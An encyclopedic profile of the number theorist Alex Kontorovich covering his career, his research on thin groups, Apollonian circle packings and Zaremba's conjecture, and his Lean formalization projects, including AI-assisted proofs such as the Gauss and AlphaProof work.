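# Alex Kontorovich: number theorist and advocate of computer-checked mathematics

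## Career, honors and public work

Alex Kontorovich is a number theorist and Distinguished Professor at Rutgers University in New Jersey, where he chairs the mathematics department. He studies whole numbers, often using geometry, and is best known among specialists for his work on thin groups, which are unusually sparse groups of integer matrices. He has also spent years explaining mathematics to the public, at a museum in New York and in online videos. Since about 2020 he has promoted Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check mathematical proofs step by step.

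His turn to Lean drew notice because he was already an established researcher with a large public audience. He had made his name with ordinary papers, written for human referees, and he already edited a journal and advised a widely read science magazine. His interest in Lean grew quickly. Kontorovich's *Biographical Sketch* (2023), a two-page CV, mentions Lean only in its last line, which lists him as a contributor to Lean's library. The Institute for Advanced Study's *Alex Kontorovich* page now lists formalized mathematics as one of his three fields. The picture at the top of Quanta Magazine's *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math* (2026), an article about the mathematician Terence Tao, uses code that Kontorovich supplied.

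### Primes, proofs and proof checkers

Analytic number theory uses calculus and complex analysis to study whole numbers, especially primes. Individual primes appear irregularly, but their totals over long stretches follow smooth curves, which calculus can describe well. The basic result of this kind is the prime number theorem, which Jacques Hadamard and Charles-Jean de la Vallée Poussin proved independently in 1896. It states that the number of primes up to x, written π(x), is close to x divided by its natural logarithm, x/ln x, in the sense that the ratio of the two approaches 1 as x grows. There are 50,847,534 primes up to one billion, and the formula gives about 48,254,942, some 5 percent too low.

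The Riemann hypothesis concerns the error in estimating how many primes there are up to x. The logarithmic integral, li(x), which adds up 1/ln t over all t up to x, is a finer estimate than x/ln x. At one billion it misses the true count by only about 1,700. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann tied this error to the zeta function, ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + …, which he extended to complex values of s. The function has zeros at the negative even numbers, called trivial zeros. Its other zeros have real parts between 0 and 1, and each adds a wave to the error. If the zero has real part β, the wave grows roughly like x^β. The hypothesis is that β is one half for every nontrivial zero, which would keep the error below a constant times √x · ln x. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) describes this as the best possible control over how far the count can stray. The reason is that the nontrivial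 zeros are mirrored across the line where the real part is one half, so any zero to the left of that line has a partner to the right that makes the error larger.

The Riemann hypothesis, which was the most famous open problem in mathematics for most of Kontorovich's career, is now a theorem. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof on November 20, 2026, that he had found with the company's model Claude. As Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reported, he published no readable paper with the full argument, only 17 million lines of Lean code. The code proves a stronger statement, the generalized Riemann hypothesis.

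Lean is a proof assistant, software that checks every step of a proof against axioms and earlier results. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. People could do this by hand in theory, but the number of steps makes a computer necessary. Leo de Moura introduced Lean in 2013 while at Microsoft and persuaded the company to make it open-source. In 2017 Mario Carneiro and Johannes Hölzl started Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics written in Lean. Hales reports that it now holds nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions, from more than 700 contributors. Users can cite standard results from the library instead of proving them again.

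Lean can confirm that code proves a formal statement, but people have to confirm that the statement means what mathematicians think it means. This limit matters for all of Kontorovich's work with Lean. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities handled the two checks separately. Experts had already vetted Mathlib's version of the hypothesis, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly. Several proof checkers, some written by outside programmers in other languages, then checked the proof and accepted it.

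Formalization means writing mathematics in a language like Lean. In autoformalization, an AI model reads an ordinary paper and produces the checkable code, which saves a great deal of labor. Hales estimates that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to stack equal balls, took about 20 years of human work and 500,000 lines. In September 2026 Anthropic announced an autoformalization of Fermat's Last Theorem that had produced 13 million lines in 11 days. Line counts somewhat overstate the difference, because AI-written code tends to be long. After Math Inc. autoformalized a theorem on sphere packing in 24 dimensions, pruning cut the code from about 500,000 lines to about 200,000.

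### From Princeton to Rutgers

Kontorovich came to the United States at age eight as a refugee from the Soviet Union, according to a biography at ICERM, a mathematics institute at Brown University. His mother is a mathematician, and in Rutgers University's *Gifted Mathematician Develops Number Theories and Melodies* he recalled that she gave her children problems to solve on long car rides. He earned his bachelor's degree at Princeton in 2002 and his doctorate at Columbia in 2007. The Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Alex V. Kontorovich* entry lists his advisers as Dorian Goldfeld and Peter Sarnak and his thesis as *The Hyperbolic Lattice Point Count in Infinite Volume with Applications to Sieves*.

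Kontorovich (2007) used the same title for a paper, whose abstract shows how early he settled on his main subject. Fermat studied which primes are sums of two squares, c² + d². Kontorovich took the same sum but allowed only pairs (c, d) that a thin group of matrices can reach from (0, 1). To find out which numbers result, he first had to count the pairs, so he developed new methods on curved surfaces of infinite area.

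His first post was as Tamarkin Assistant Professor at Brown, from 2007 to 2010. Brown University (2007) introduced him as someone who likes questions that have gone unanswered for a couple of thousand years, such as how many pairs of primes differ by two. "Most of these problems are hopeless," he told the student newspaper, The Brown Daily Herald, in *Math prof doubles as musician* (2007), though he added that there are always partial answers to find. He also said he hoped for a permanent job in the New York area, and his later moves kept him near it. After a year at Stony Brook on Long Island, he went to Yale in 2011, which promoted him to associate professor in 2014.

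He moved to Rutgers the same year. The department's size and depth attracted him, as did the presence of Henryk Iwaniec, a leading expert on prime numbers. Rutgers made him a full professor in 2017 and a Distinguished Professor in 2023. He was also a member of the Institute for Advanced Study, an independent research center in Princeton, in 2009–10, in 2013–14 and in the spring of 2016.

The date Kontorovich became chair of the department is less clear. Rutgers University's *Alex Kontorovich* directory page lists him as chair without a starting date, and his June 2023 CV does not mention the post. The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times story from October 2026, also identifies him as chair. Koslowe (2025) wrote in Yeshiva University's student newspaper that Stephen Miller had chaired the Rutgers department before joining Yeshiva in the fall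 of 2025. If Miller was chair until he left, Kontorovich's term began in 2025 or later, but Koslowe does not say when Miller stepped down.

He has supervised eleven doctoral students; the first graduated from Princeton in 2012 and the most recent from Rutgers in 2024. By mid-2023 he had also advised eight postdoctoral researchers. In four summers between 2015 and 2022 he ran research projects for a total of 17 undergraduates, and by his count 11 of them went on to doctoral programs in science or mathematics. He also plays klezmer and jazz on saxophone and clarinet, and released an album, *Deep Minor*, in 2007.

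### Honors

Most of his fellowships came between 2013 and 2018. He held an Alfred P. Sloan Research Fellowship, for promising early-career researchers, from 2013 to 2016. In 2017 the American Mathematical Society elected him a Fellow, a title that recognizes members' contributions to research, exposition or the profession. That year he also became a Kavli Fellow of the National Academy of Sciences, which chooses young scientists for its Frontiers of Science meetings. For 2017–18 he had both a Simons Fellowship, which extends a professor's one-term sabbatical to a full year of research, and a von Neumann Fellowship at the Institute for Advanced Study, for mid-career mathematicians.

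The Levi L. Conant Prize is the honor most directly related to Kontorovich's public work, because it rewards explanation. According to the University of Bristol's *Levi L. Conant Prize* page, it goes each year to the best expository paper published in the previous five years in either the *Notices* or the *Bulletin* of the American Mathematical Society. Kontorovich won it for "From Apollonius to Zaremba", a survey of problems about thin groups. The society praised the article for introducing a new and fruitful field of number theory that had shed light even on some ancient problems. Sarnak, his adviser, had shared the prize in 2003, and Tao, with whom he later started a large formalization project, had shared it in 2005.

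The American Mathematical Society's *Browse Prizes and Awards* list shows that Kontorovich won the prize in 2014 and that John Baez and John Huerta won it in 2013. His CV also gives 2014, but the ICERM biography and the Simons Foundation's *Alex Kontorovich, Ph.D* page both give 2013. The article came out that year, which may explain the error.

In 2026 he spoke at the International Congress of Mathematicians in Philadelphia. The congress meets every four years, and an invitation to lecture there is one of the main honors in mathematics. The Rutgers University mathematics department announced the invitation but did not specify the type of lecture. The Simons Foundation's *AI Will Be Top of Mind at ICM, Math’s Biggest Conference* (2026) called it a plenary lecture and gave the subject as autoformalization. He took up that subject more recently than number theory.

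### Journals, museum and video

From 2019 to 2022 Kontorovich was editor-in-chief of *Experimental Mathematics*, a journal for results and conjectures from computation. During those years the journal put together a special issue on proof assistants. He joined the board of the Association for Mathematical Research in 2021, and in 2023 he became the founding managing editor of the *Journal of the Association for Mathematical Research*.

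His longest-running public role is dean of academic content at the National Museum of Mathematics (MoMath) in Manhattan, a position he has held since 2018. He led two regular programs there, "Ask a Mathematician — Anything!", in which the audience asked the questions, and another in which mathematicians talked about their lives and experiences. On September 1, 2020, he also began a year as the museum's Distinguished Visiting Professor for the Public Dissemination of Mathematics, a post that Fields Medalist Manjul Bhargava had held two years earlier.

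The Daily Targum's *Rutgers professor discusses new position at National Museum of Mathematics* describes the two courses he planned for that year. The fall course followed mathematics from ancient to modern times and covered questions such as what algebra is and where it came from, and the spring course was about mathematics and music. GMNews' *National Museum of Mathematics appoints local resident as distinguished visiting professor* (2020) names the matching public programs, "Fall into History" and "Spring into Sound". The pandemic had closed the building, so the museum was streaming its events, and its director said that people in more than 90 countries had taken an interest since it went online.

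He told Rutgers University afterwards that his aim for the year had been to show the public that people still do research in mathematics. Most people, he said, think it was all worked out hundreds of years ago. He also thought it reasonable for the public to ask why anyone should care about pure mathematics. He answered that societies that fund such thinking have always gained from it in the end, and gave the example of secure internet communication, which rests on questions that people asked 300 years ago for no practical reason.

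Since 2017 he has also sat on the scientific board of Quanta Magazine, an online publication that covers mathematics in unusual depth with support from the Simons Foundation. On his home page, Kontorovich asks readers to send him new results that the magazine might cover. He jokes that complaints about articles should go to Steven Strogatz, the other mathematician on the board.

His best-known solo appearance is in "The Riemann Hypothesis, Explained", a video published by Quanta Magazine in January 2021, in which he introduces the problem to a general audience. According to his CV, it won a Telly Award, a prize for video and television, in 2022. He has also made videos with Veritasium, a popular science channel, and 3Blue1Brown, which specializes in animated mathematics. By his own count, his videos had more than 100 million views in total by June 2023, though much of that must reflect the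 channels' very large regular audiences. Plus reported that he and Strogatz appeared together at the 2026 congress in a live recording of *The Joy of Why*, the podcast Strogatz hosts with the physicist Janna Levin.

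## Research on thin groups, circle packings and continued fractions

Kontorovich made his name with two problems that can be stated in elementary terms. One is to find which whole numbers occur as curvatures in a pattern of touching circles, and the other is to find which occur as denominators of a certain kind of fraction. In *From Apollonius To Zaremba*, the survey that won him the Conant Prize, Kontorovich (2012) explained that both problems come down to the same question about thin families of matrices, though they look unrelated. His main results on them are joint work with the analyst Jean Bourgain, whom he thanks in the survey for "generous tutelage".

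### Circles with whole-number curvatures

The curvature of a circle is one divided by its radius, so small circles have large curvatures. Suppose that four circles all touch one another and have curvatures a, b, c and d. Descartes found in 1643 that

(a + b + c + d)² = 2(a² + b² + c² + d²).

If one circle encloses the other three, its curvature counts as negative. For example, a circle of radius 1 can contain two circles of radius 1/2 side by side and a circle of radius 1/3 in the gap above them. The curvatures are −1, 2, 2 and 3. Their sum is 6, their squares add up to 18, and 6² = 2 × 18.

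An Apollonian packing grows from four such circles by endlessly filling each gap with another touching circle. Apollonius of Perga proved that exactly two circles touch three given circles that touch one another. If a, b and c stay fixed, Descartes' relation becomes a quadratic equation for the fourth curvature, and its two solutions add up to 2(a + b + c). The new circle's curvature is therefore twice the sum of the three fixed curvatures, minus the old fourth one. Replacing −1 gives 2(2 + 2 + 3) + 1 = 15. Replacing one of the 2s gives 2(−1 + 2 + 3) − 2 = 6, and replacing 3 gives another 3, the mirror image in the lower gap. Because the starting curvatures are integers and the rule only adds, subtracts and doubles, every curvature in the packing is an integer.

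### Why the group is thin

Each replacement multiplies the list of four curvatures by a 4-by-4 matrix of integers. Each position in the list has its own matrix, and the products of these four matrices make up the Apollonian group. Applying the group to the starting list gives the curvatures of every set of four mutually touching circles in the packing.

All of these matrices preserve Descartes' relation, but so do many other integer matrices, which together form a larger and much better understood group. The Apollonian group has infinite index in this larger group, so it takes infinitely many shifted copies of the smaller group to fill the larger one. Yet any polynomial in the matrix entries that vanishes on the whole Apollonian group also vanishes on the larger group, so polynomial equations cannot distinguish the two. A group with both properties is called thin. When the larger group is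 applied to a starting list, the number of resulting lists with all entries below T grows like T², while for the sparser Apollonian group it grows only like T to the power 1.3057.

The usual way of proving such counts also fails when the group has infinite index. The group acts on three-dimensional hyperbolic space by reflections, and one can fold the space so that points the group carries to one another become a single point. If the folded space has finite volume, mathematicians can break the counting function into the space's natural vibrations, much as one breaks a sound into pure tones. The lowest vibration is a constant function, which supplies the main term of the count. For a thin group, the folded space has infinite volume, so a constant function on it has infinite total size. It therefore drops out of the expansion and can no longer supply the main term.

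### Counting the circles

In *Apollonian circle packings and closed horospheres on hyperbolic 3-manifolds*, Kontorovich and Oh (2008) proved that the number of circles with curvature at most T in any bounded packing grows like c·T^α, where α is about 1.30568 and c depends on the packing. The ratio of the two approaches 1 as T grows. Raising T tenfold multiplies the number of circles by about 20. The exponent α is the same for every packing and is the fractal dimension of what remains of the plane after removing the insides of all the circles. David Boyd had shown in 1982 that the number grows at roughly this rate, but his computer experiments made him wonder whether the formula needed an extra logarithmic factor, which the 2008 theorem ruled out.

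The proof replaces the missing constant function with a lowest vibration supplied by the work of Samuel Patterson and Dennis Sullivan. This function is positive everywhere but not constant, and its eigenvalue is α(2 − α), about 0.91. Kontorovich and Oh then turned the count into a question about horospheres, surfaces that one can picture as horizontal sheets at height y above the floor of hyperbolic space. As y falls toward zero, the sheet expands and winds through the folded space. They showed that the integral of a fixed function over the sheet shrinks like y^(2 − α) times a constant proportional to that function's overlap with the lowest vibration. The exponent in the circle count comes from this rate. The usual estimates gave an error larger than the main term, so they built an argument that reduces the error each time it is repeated. After finitely many repetitions, the error is smaller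 than the main term.

### Which integers appear

The formula counts circles, so it counts a curvature again each time it recurs. Determining which integers occur at all is harder. A packing has about N^1.3057 circles with curvature below N but only N integers are available, so a typical integer ought to appear many times. Some integers never appear because of their remainders. In the packing that starts from −1, 2, 2 and 3, every curvature leaves a remainder of 2, 3, 6, 11, 14, 15, 18 or 23 when divided by 24. Integers with one of these remainders are called admissible. In 2003 Ronald Graham and four colleagues conjectured that every sufficiently large admissible integer is the curvature of some circle in the packing, and Elena Fuchs and Katherine Sanden later refined the conjecture. It is called the local-global conjecture because, if it is true, remainders (local information) determine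 which large integers occur (global information).

In the same packing, the circles that touch both the outer circle and one chosen circle of curvature 2 have curvatures n² + 2, which gives 2, 3, 6, 11, 18 and so on. This chain alone yields about √N different curvatures up to N. Graham's group used such chains for the first lower bound. Sarnak raised it to a constant times N/√(log N), and Bourgain and Fuchs raised it to a fixed proportion of all integers. In 2012 Bourgain and Kontorovich proved that the curvatures have density one among the admissible integers, meaning that the share of admissible integers up to N that occur approaches 100 percent as N grows. Infinitely many exceptions are still possible, but the sharper form of the theorem shows that at most a constant times N^(1 − η) admissible integers up to N are missing, for some fixed η greater than zero.

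### Zaremba's conjecture

A continued fraction writes a number between 0 and 1 as 1/(a₁ + 1/(a₂ + 1/(a₃ + …))), where the positive integers a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on are its partial quotients. In the early 1970s, Stanisław Zaremba conjectured that there is a fixed bound such that, for every positive integer d, some fraction b/d in lowest terms has all its partial quotients within that bound. He suggested a bound of 5. The smallest bound that works for the denominator 6 is 5, because the only fractions to try are 1/6, whose single partial quotient is 6, and 5/6 = 1/(1 + 1/5), whose partial quotients are 1 and 5.

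Zaremba came to this from numerical integration, where one estimates an average over a square by sampling points that should be evenly spread. Small partial quotients give well-spread points. They also matter for simple random number generators, and Kontorovich compares two such generators with the same modulus, 4547. The fraction 3523/4547 has no partial quotient above 3, and its generator's points fill the square evenly. The fraction 3535/4547 has a partial quotient of 35, and anyone who knows one number from its generator can guess the next about one time in ten.

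Continued fractions, like circle packings, can be described with matrices. For each allowed partial quotient a, take the 2-by-2 matrix with rows (0, 1) and (1, a). Multiplying the matrices for 1 and 5 gives a matrix whose right-hand column is 5, 6, the numerator and denominator of 5/6. Every denominator is the bottom-right entry of such a product. The products form a semigroup, since inverses are not allowed, and their right-hand columns are thin among all pairs of integers. In both problems, one multiplies a fixed starting vector by matrices from a thin family and asks which integers appear in a given position.

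In *On Zaremba's Conjecture* (2011), Bourgain and Kontorovich proved the conjecture for a set of denominators of density one, with a bound of 50. There had been virtually no progress before this theorem, according to *Independent Sets and Continued Fractions* (2026), which applies results on the conjecture to graphs. Shinnyih Huang, a doctoral student of Kontorovich's, later reduced the bound to 5. Bourgain and Kontorovich also found a flaw in a stronger conjecture by Doug Hensley, which allowed any finite list of partial quotients that was rich enough by a measure of fractal dimension. The list 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 is rich enough, but its denominators never leave remainder 3 when divided by 4. Remainders can therefore rule out integers here too, though they rule out none when the list runs from 1 to 50.

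### The circle method

The proofs of both density theorems use the circle method, which G. H. Hardy and J. E. Littlewood developed about a century ago. Let R(n) be the number of matrices of size up to N in the family that produce the integer n. The aim is to show that R(n) is greater than zero. Each matrix that produces an integer m contributes a wave e^(2πimθ), where θ runs once around a circle, from 0 to 1. Let S(θ) be the sum of these waves. Integrating S(θ)·e^(−2πinθ) around the circle gives exactly R(n), because the terms from matrices that produce other integers integrate to zero.

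Hardy and Littlewood divided the circle into two parts. On the "major arcs", close to fractions with small denominators q, many waves line up and S(θ) is large. Its size there depends on how evenly the matrices spread over the possible remainders modulo q. Bourgain and Kontorovich controlled this with expander graphs, networks in which a random walk soon becomes almost equally likely to be at any point. The major arcs then contribute about M/N to R(n), multiplied by a factor that depends on remainders, where M is the number of matrices used. M grows faster than N, so this main term grows with N.

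On the rest of the circle, the "minor arcs", the waves should mostly cancel and leave a small error. To prove the result for every large n, they would have had to show that the error is smaller than the main term for each n, which they could not do. Instead they bounded the sum of the squared errors over all n. An admissible integer that no matrix produces must have an error at least as large as its main term, so it adds at least about (M/N)² to the sum. If a fixed share of the integers were missing, the sum would exceed the bound, so missing integers must be rare. This does not prove that any particular integer is present. Bourgain and Kontorovich had first proved a theorem of this type in 2010, for thin families of Pythagorean triples.

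### The local-global conjecture fails

In 2023 a summer research program for students at the University of Colorado Boulder led to a disproof of the conjecture that every large admissible integer appears. Haag, Kertzer and colleagues (2023), in *The local-global conjecture for Apollonian circle packings is false*, showed that many packings miss infinitely many admissible integers, even though they contain almost every one. The packing that starts from −3, 5, 8 and 8 contains no perfect squares, although remainders modulo 24 allow the square of every multiple of 6, such as 36, 144 and 324.

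Their proof assigns a sign to every circle. For a circle of curvature n, the sign is the Kronecker symbol (c/n), where c is the curvature of a touching circle and has no factor in common with n. If n is an odd prime, the sign is +1 if c and some perfect square leave the same remainder when divided by n, and −1 otherwise. Every choice of touching circle gives the same sign, because modulo n all their curvatures are squares multiplied by one fixed number. If two touching circles have curvatures a and b with no common factor, quadratic reciprocity, the classical law that relates (a/b) to (b/a), implies that they have the same sign. A chain of such pairs connects any two circles, so every circle in the packing has the same sign. In this packing the sign is −1, because 8 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 5 and no perfect square does. A circle whose curvature was a perfect square would have sign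 +1, so the packing contains no such circle.

Some packings have a similar obstruction involving fourth powers. The thin group has both obstructions, but the larger group that preserves Descartes' relation has neither. The paper sorts packings into types by remainders and signs, and only two types have neither obstruction. The packing that starts from −1, 2, 2 and 3 belongs to one of them, so the original conjecture may still hold there. For the other types, Haag and colleagues conjecture instead that only finitely many admissible integers are missing apart from these families of squares and fourth powers. Their computations, up to limits between 10 billion and 1 trillion, appear to support this. They also note that in 2019 Kontorovich proved a local-global theorem for Soddy packings, which use spheres instead of circles. *The Local-Global Conjecture is False for Generalized Circle Packings*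 (2025) extended the disproof to a wider class of circle packings.

The density-one theorem still holds because squares are rare. In the packing from −3, 5, 8 and 8, about 250,000 integers up to one million are admissible, and only 166 of those, less than 0.07 percent, are squares. The obstructions remove on the order of √N integers up to N, and the theorem allows these exceptions because their share approaches zero as N grows.

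### A full proof of Zaremba's conjecture

Zaremba's conjecture, by contrast, has been proved. Shkredov (2026), in *On some results of Korobov and Larcher and Zaremba's conjecture*, proved it for every denominator without a repeated prime factor, including every prime. These denominators make up only about 61 percent of the integers, but the result for primes was new, because primes have density zero and a density-one theorem need not cover any of them. In May, Zhang (2026), in *Expansion in $\text{SL}_2(\mathbb Z/q\mathbb Z)$ and Zaremba's conjecture*, extended the proof to every denominator. Zhang thanks Kontorovich for discussions and is probably the doctoral student of that name listed in Kontorovich's CV under Stony Brook, 2014.

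Both proofs take one denominator q at a time and turn the problem into counting solutions of an equation modulo q. They then use the fact that suitable sets of 2-by-2 matrices modulo q grow quickly under multiplication. Shkredov could use this growth only for certain q, and Zhang extended it to all q. The resulting bound is very large, and according to Zhang, reducing it to 5, or to any reasonable size, would take a new idea. The older approach gives the better bound of 5, but only for almost every denominator. No AI system appears to have contributed a result on Zaremba's conjecture or on Apollonian packings.

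### Where long proofs go wrong

Proofs like these are hard to check. In *The Shape of Math To Come*, Kontorovich (2025) describes from experience arguments in analytic number theory that run to scores of pages and combine many lemmas, or intermediate results. Each lemma holds only when its parameters lie within certain ranges, and at the end all the ranges have to fit together. In the circle method, for example, one has to choose how wide the major arcs are, how large q may be and which matrices to include, and a choice that helps one estimate can spoil another. The first Zaremba theorem needed a fractal dimension above 307/312, and constants that strange usually come from fitting such ranges together.

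A referee can find every lemma correct and still miss that two of them never apply at the same time. Kontorovich writes that one wrong minus sign deep in the middle of a paper can invalidate the main theorem. He loves this part of the subject but calls it "treacherous". When the difficulty is only messy algebra, he can check it once with a program such as Mathematica and stop worrying about it. He wanted software that would do the same for the logic and parameter ranges of a whole paper.

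## From number theory to Lean: the formalization projects

### First steps, 2020 to 2022

Kontorovich first heard of Lean in September 2020, while teaching complex analysis. (His 2024 slides, *Polymath-type Projects in the age of Formalized Mathematics*, give the year as 2000, an obvious slip, since Lean dates from 2013.) Mathlib had little complex analysis, and he thought he could help.

That year he and Brandon Gomes wrote a statement of the Riemann hypothesis in Lean. They were not trying to prove it, but even stating it requires an exact definition of the zeta function, which is easy to get wrong. As Kontorovich later explained, every function in Lean must have a value at every input. Mathlib therefore sets 1/0 equal to 0 and gives its zeta function an arbitrary value at s = 1, where mathematicians leave it undefined. If that value were 0, the usual statement of the hypothesis would be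 false merely because 1 would count as a nontrivial zero with real part 1 instead of 1/2. David Loeffler and Michael Stoll, who later wrote Mathlib's definition, worked out the value and found that it is not 0.

His first file in Mathlib, written in 2021 with Heather Macbeth and Marc Masdeu, is closer to his own research. It describes how a real 2-by-2 matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d) sends a complex number z to (az + b)/(cz + d). If ad − bc is positive, points in the upper half-plane, where the imaginary part is positive, stay there. This half-plane is a standard model of hyperbolic geometry, the setting for much of his work on thin groups.

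As editor of *Experimental Mathematics*, he also ran a special issue on proof assistants. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* dates the issue to 2023, but his foreword appeared in the 2022 volume. He told the foundation that a journal has to judge whether a paper is correct and whether it is interesting, and that Lean helps only with correctness. For example, Lean can certify that 17 plus 18 equals 35, even though the result is not interesting.

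He credits Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, with drawing him in through online lectures and encouragement. He says he continued only thanks to Macbeth's patient guidance. Paul Nelson first showed him what large language models could do, and Christian Szegedy persuaded him that autoformalization was central. He is most grateful to Leo de Moura for creating Lean.

### Why formalize the prime number theorem again?

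Kontorovich and Terence Tao opened the Prime Number Theorem And More project, or PNT+, to volunteers on January 31, 2024. Others had already formalized the theorem at least four times: Jeremy Avigad and colleagues in the proof assistant Isabelle in 2005, John Harrison in HOL Light in 2009, Mario Carneiro in Metamath in 2016, and Manuel Eberl and Lawrence Paulson in Isabelle again in 2018. But Lean still had no proof, and its users cannot simply cite one written for another system.

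The more specific reason was Buzzard's plan to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. Kontorovich expected that project to need the Chebotarev density theorem, which describes how often a polynomial factors in each possible way modulo a prime. For example, x² + 1 factors modulo 5, as (x + 2)(x − 2), but not modulo 7. Among odd primes, it factors exactly when the prime leaves remainder 1 after division by 4, and about half of all primes do. Dirichlet's theorem, a special case of Chebotarev's, describes how often primes leave a given remainder. The prime number theorem was the natural place to start, and Kontorovich wanted a proof whose methods would extend to the more general theorems.

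### Three versions of the theorem

The project's blueprint, *Prime Number Theorem And*, laid out three approaches, which Kontorovich later labeled weak, medium and strong. The weak version is the prime number theorem itself, and the other two also bound the error. They use ψ(x), which adds ln p for every power of a prime p up to x. The prime number theorem is equivalent to saying that ψ(x)/x approaches 1. In slides for a 2025 workshop, Kontorovich stated the medium version as

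|ψ(x) − x| ≤ C·x·exp(−c(ln x)^(1/10))

for large x and some positive constants C and c. The strong version, which mathematicians call the classical one, replaces 1/10 with 1/2. If c were 1, then for x = 10^100 the exponential factor would be about 18 percent in the medium version and about one part in four million in the strong one. The best exponent known when he gave the talks was about 3/5, and he jokingly set improving it to 1, which would follow from the Riemann hypothesis, as an exercise.

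The exponent depends on where the zeta function is known to have no zeros. One can write ψ(x) as an integral along a vertical line to the right of the point 1 in the complex plane. Moving the line left across 1, where the zeta function is infinite, produces the main term x, and the rest is the error. The error shrinks as the line moves further left, but the argument works only in a region without zeros. The medium proof uses a region that, up to height T, extends left to 1 − A/(ln T)^9 for some constant A. Apart from smaller factors, the shifted line then contributes an error of x·exp(−A ln x/(ln T)^9), and cutting it off at height T adds about x/T. The two errors balance when ln T is about (ln x)^(1/10). The classical region has ln T in place of (ln T)^9, so the same calculation gives an exponent of 1/2.

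Mathlib lacked much of the complex analysis for this argument. Textbooks integrate along quite general curves, which are awkward to define in Lean, and often rely on the fact that a closed curve has an inside and an outside, which is tedious to prove formally. Kontorovich avoided both problems by using only rectangles. Mathlib already contained a theorem showing that the integral of a well-behaved function around a rectangle is zero. If the function becomes infinite at one point inside, one can cut the rectangle into nine smaller ones with that point in the middle piece. The integrals around the other eight are zero, so the original integral equals the one around the middle piece, which can be as small as one likes. For the function 1/s around a small square centered at 0, the top and bottom sides together give πi, and so do the left and right sides. The total is 2πi, the standard answer,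 and the calculation uses nothing more advanced than the arctangent.

### How volunteers divided the work

A blueprint is a detailed proof in ordinary mathematical language, with each lemma linked to its Lean code. Software by Patrick Massot turns it into a dependency graph showing which results each lemma needs and whether anyone has formalized them. Every few weeks Kontorovich picked out the lemmas that were ready to formalize and posted them in the project's online chat. Volunteers claimed tasks there before starting, to avoid duplicating work. The first task in *Outstanding Tasks V6* (Kontorovich, 2024) would complete Dirichlet's theorem, and Stoll claimed it.

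When someone submitted a proof, Kontorovich had to check only that the statement was right, because Lean checked the rest. He contrasted this with Polymath, a series of open online collaborations that began around 2009, in which the leaders had to judge every stranger's idea themselves. He still had to plan the project. The blueprint was incomplete at the start, and he and his collaborators reorganized it several times, adding detail with each new task list.

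The volunteers finished the weak version on April 8, 2024. Stoll had already reduced it to one missing result, the Wiener–Ikehara theorem, which gives a sum's rate of growth from the behavior of a related function. The work also added basic Fourier analysis to Mathlib. That spring, Shuhao Song and Bowen Yao used a much larger library of complex analysis to formalize the strong version in Isabelle, which they said took about a month.

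PNT+ slowed after that. In September, Kontorovich apologized for the long delay and said that he and Vláďa Sedláček had spent the summer quietly finishing most of the bounds on the zeta function (Kontorovich 2024, *restarting progress*). He also asked for help cleaning up the code, which was long and repetitive. Rémy Degenne, another Lean user, warned that the longer the project waited to move results into Mathlib, the less likely its main theorems were to get there.

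### The 2025 workshop

In June 2025 the Simons Foundation hosted a two-week Lean workshop in New York for 57 graduate students, postdocs and early-career researchers. Kontorovich, Macbeth and Antoine Chambert-Loir led it. In the second week some participants worked on the medium version eight hours a day for five days, on tasks that volunteers had previously done in spare time at weekends. Kontorovich kept these tasks out of the main chat so that experienced users would not finish them first.

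He told the foundation that he then "just put in the last step", though that took a few more weeks. On July 5, Irving (2025) wrote in *Things to work on* that the medium version was very close, and Kontorovich replied that he was giving the newcomers another week or so to finish. The Zulip Chat Archive's index of the project's discussions, *PrimeNumberTheorem+*, lists a thread titled "MediumPNT is Done!" with a last message on July 29. The strong version was still missing. Kontorovich proposed pausing to clean up the code and break it into pieces small enough for Mathlib.

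Kontorovich also sits on the strategic advisory board of the Lean Focused Research Organization, the nonprofit that develops Lean, and disclosed this in his 2025 essay. The organization has received $5 million from Simons Foundation International and support from the Simons Foundation. The foundation therefore had an interest in the success of both the workshop and Lean.

### AlphaProof

In May 2025, during a sabbatical at the Institute for Advanced Study, Kontorovich tried AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that searches for proofs in Lean, on unfinished parts of PNT+. Thomas Hubert, one of AlphaProof's leaders, ran the test with him. One task was to show that the zeta function has absolute value at least 1 at every point close enough to s = 1, excluding s = 1 itself. A mathematician sees this at once, because the function grows without bound there, but the formal proof takes many small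 steps. AlphaProof found a proof, although its training had covered only high-school olympiad problems. Even an expert could barely follow the proof, but Kontorovich didn't mind, because he already knew the statement was true and only wanted to move on.

AlphaProof also disproved many of the other statements Kontorovich had written. Its designers made it search for a proof and a disproof at the same time to handle olympiad problems that ask for an answer. For these problems, it generates about 100 possible answers and quickly rules out most of them. The disproofs caught mistakes in Kontorovich's translations into Lean. Usually he had left out an assumption, and he could add it and try again.

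### Gauss and the strong version

On September 11, 2025, the startup Math, Inc., led by Jesse Han, Jared Lichtman and Szegedy, announced that its AI agent Gauss had formalized the strong version. In the abstract for their talk *Gauss* (2025), Lichtman and Han described this as completing a challenge Kontorovich and Tao had set in January 2024. According to Math, Inc., the formalization has about 25,000 lines of code and 1,100 theorems and definitions. It took about three weeks.

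People still did much of the work. In *Math, Inc, and Gauss discussion*, Poiroux (2025) answered other Lean users' questions on the company's behalf. He said humans wrote the blueprint, though a language model supplied some of its informal proofs. When Gauss failed at a step, a mathematician broke it into smaller ones, and one lemma needed a network of supporting lemmas. People also checked the most important Lean statements. Gauss wrote the four files on complex analysis and the zeta function. Three others, including the one with the final theorem, were adapted from PNT+. The team changed some statements to fit the new exponent, and Gauss repaired the proofs. The number theorist Maksym Radziwill, who had worked on the medium version, noticed that the new code contained large parts of it with only minor changes. Poiroux said the company had not trained Gauss on PNT+.

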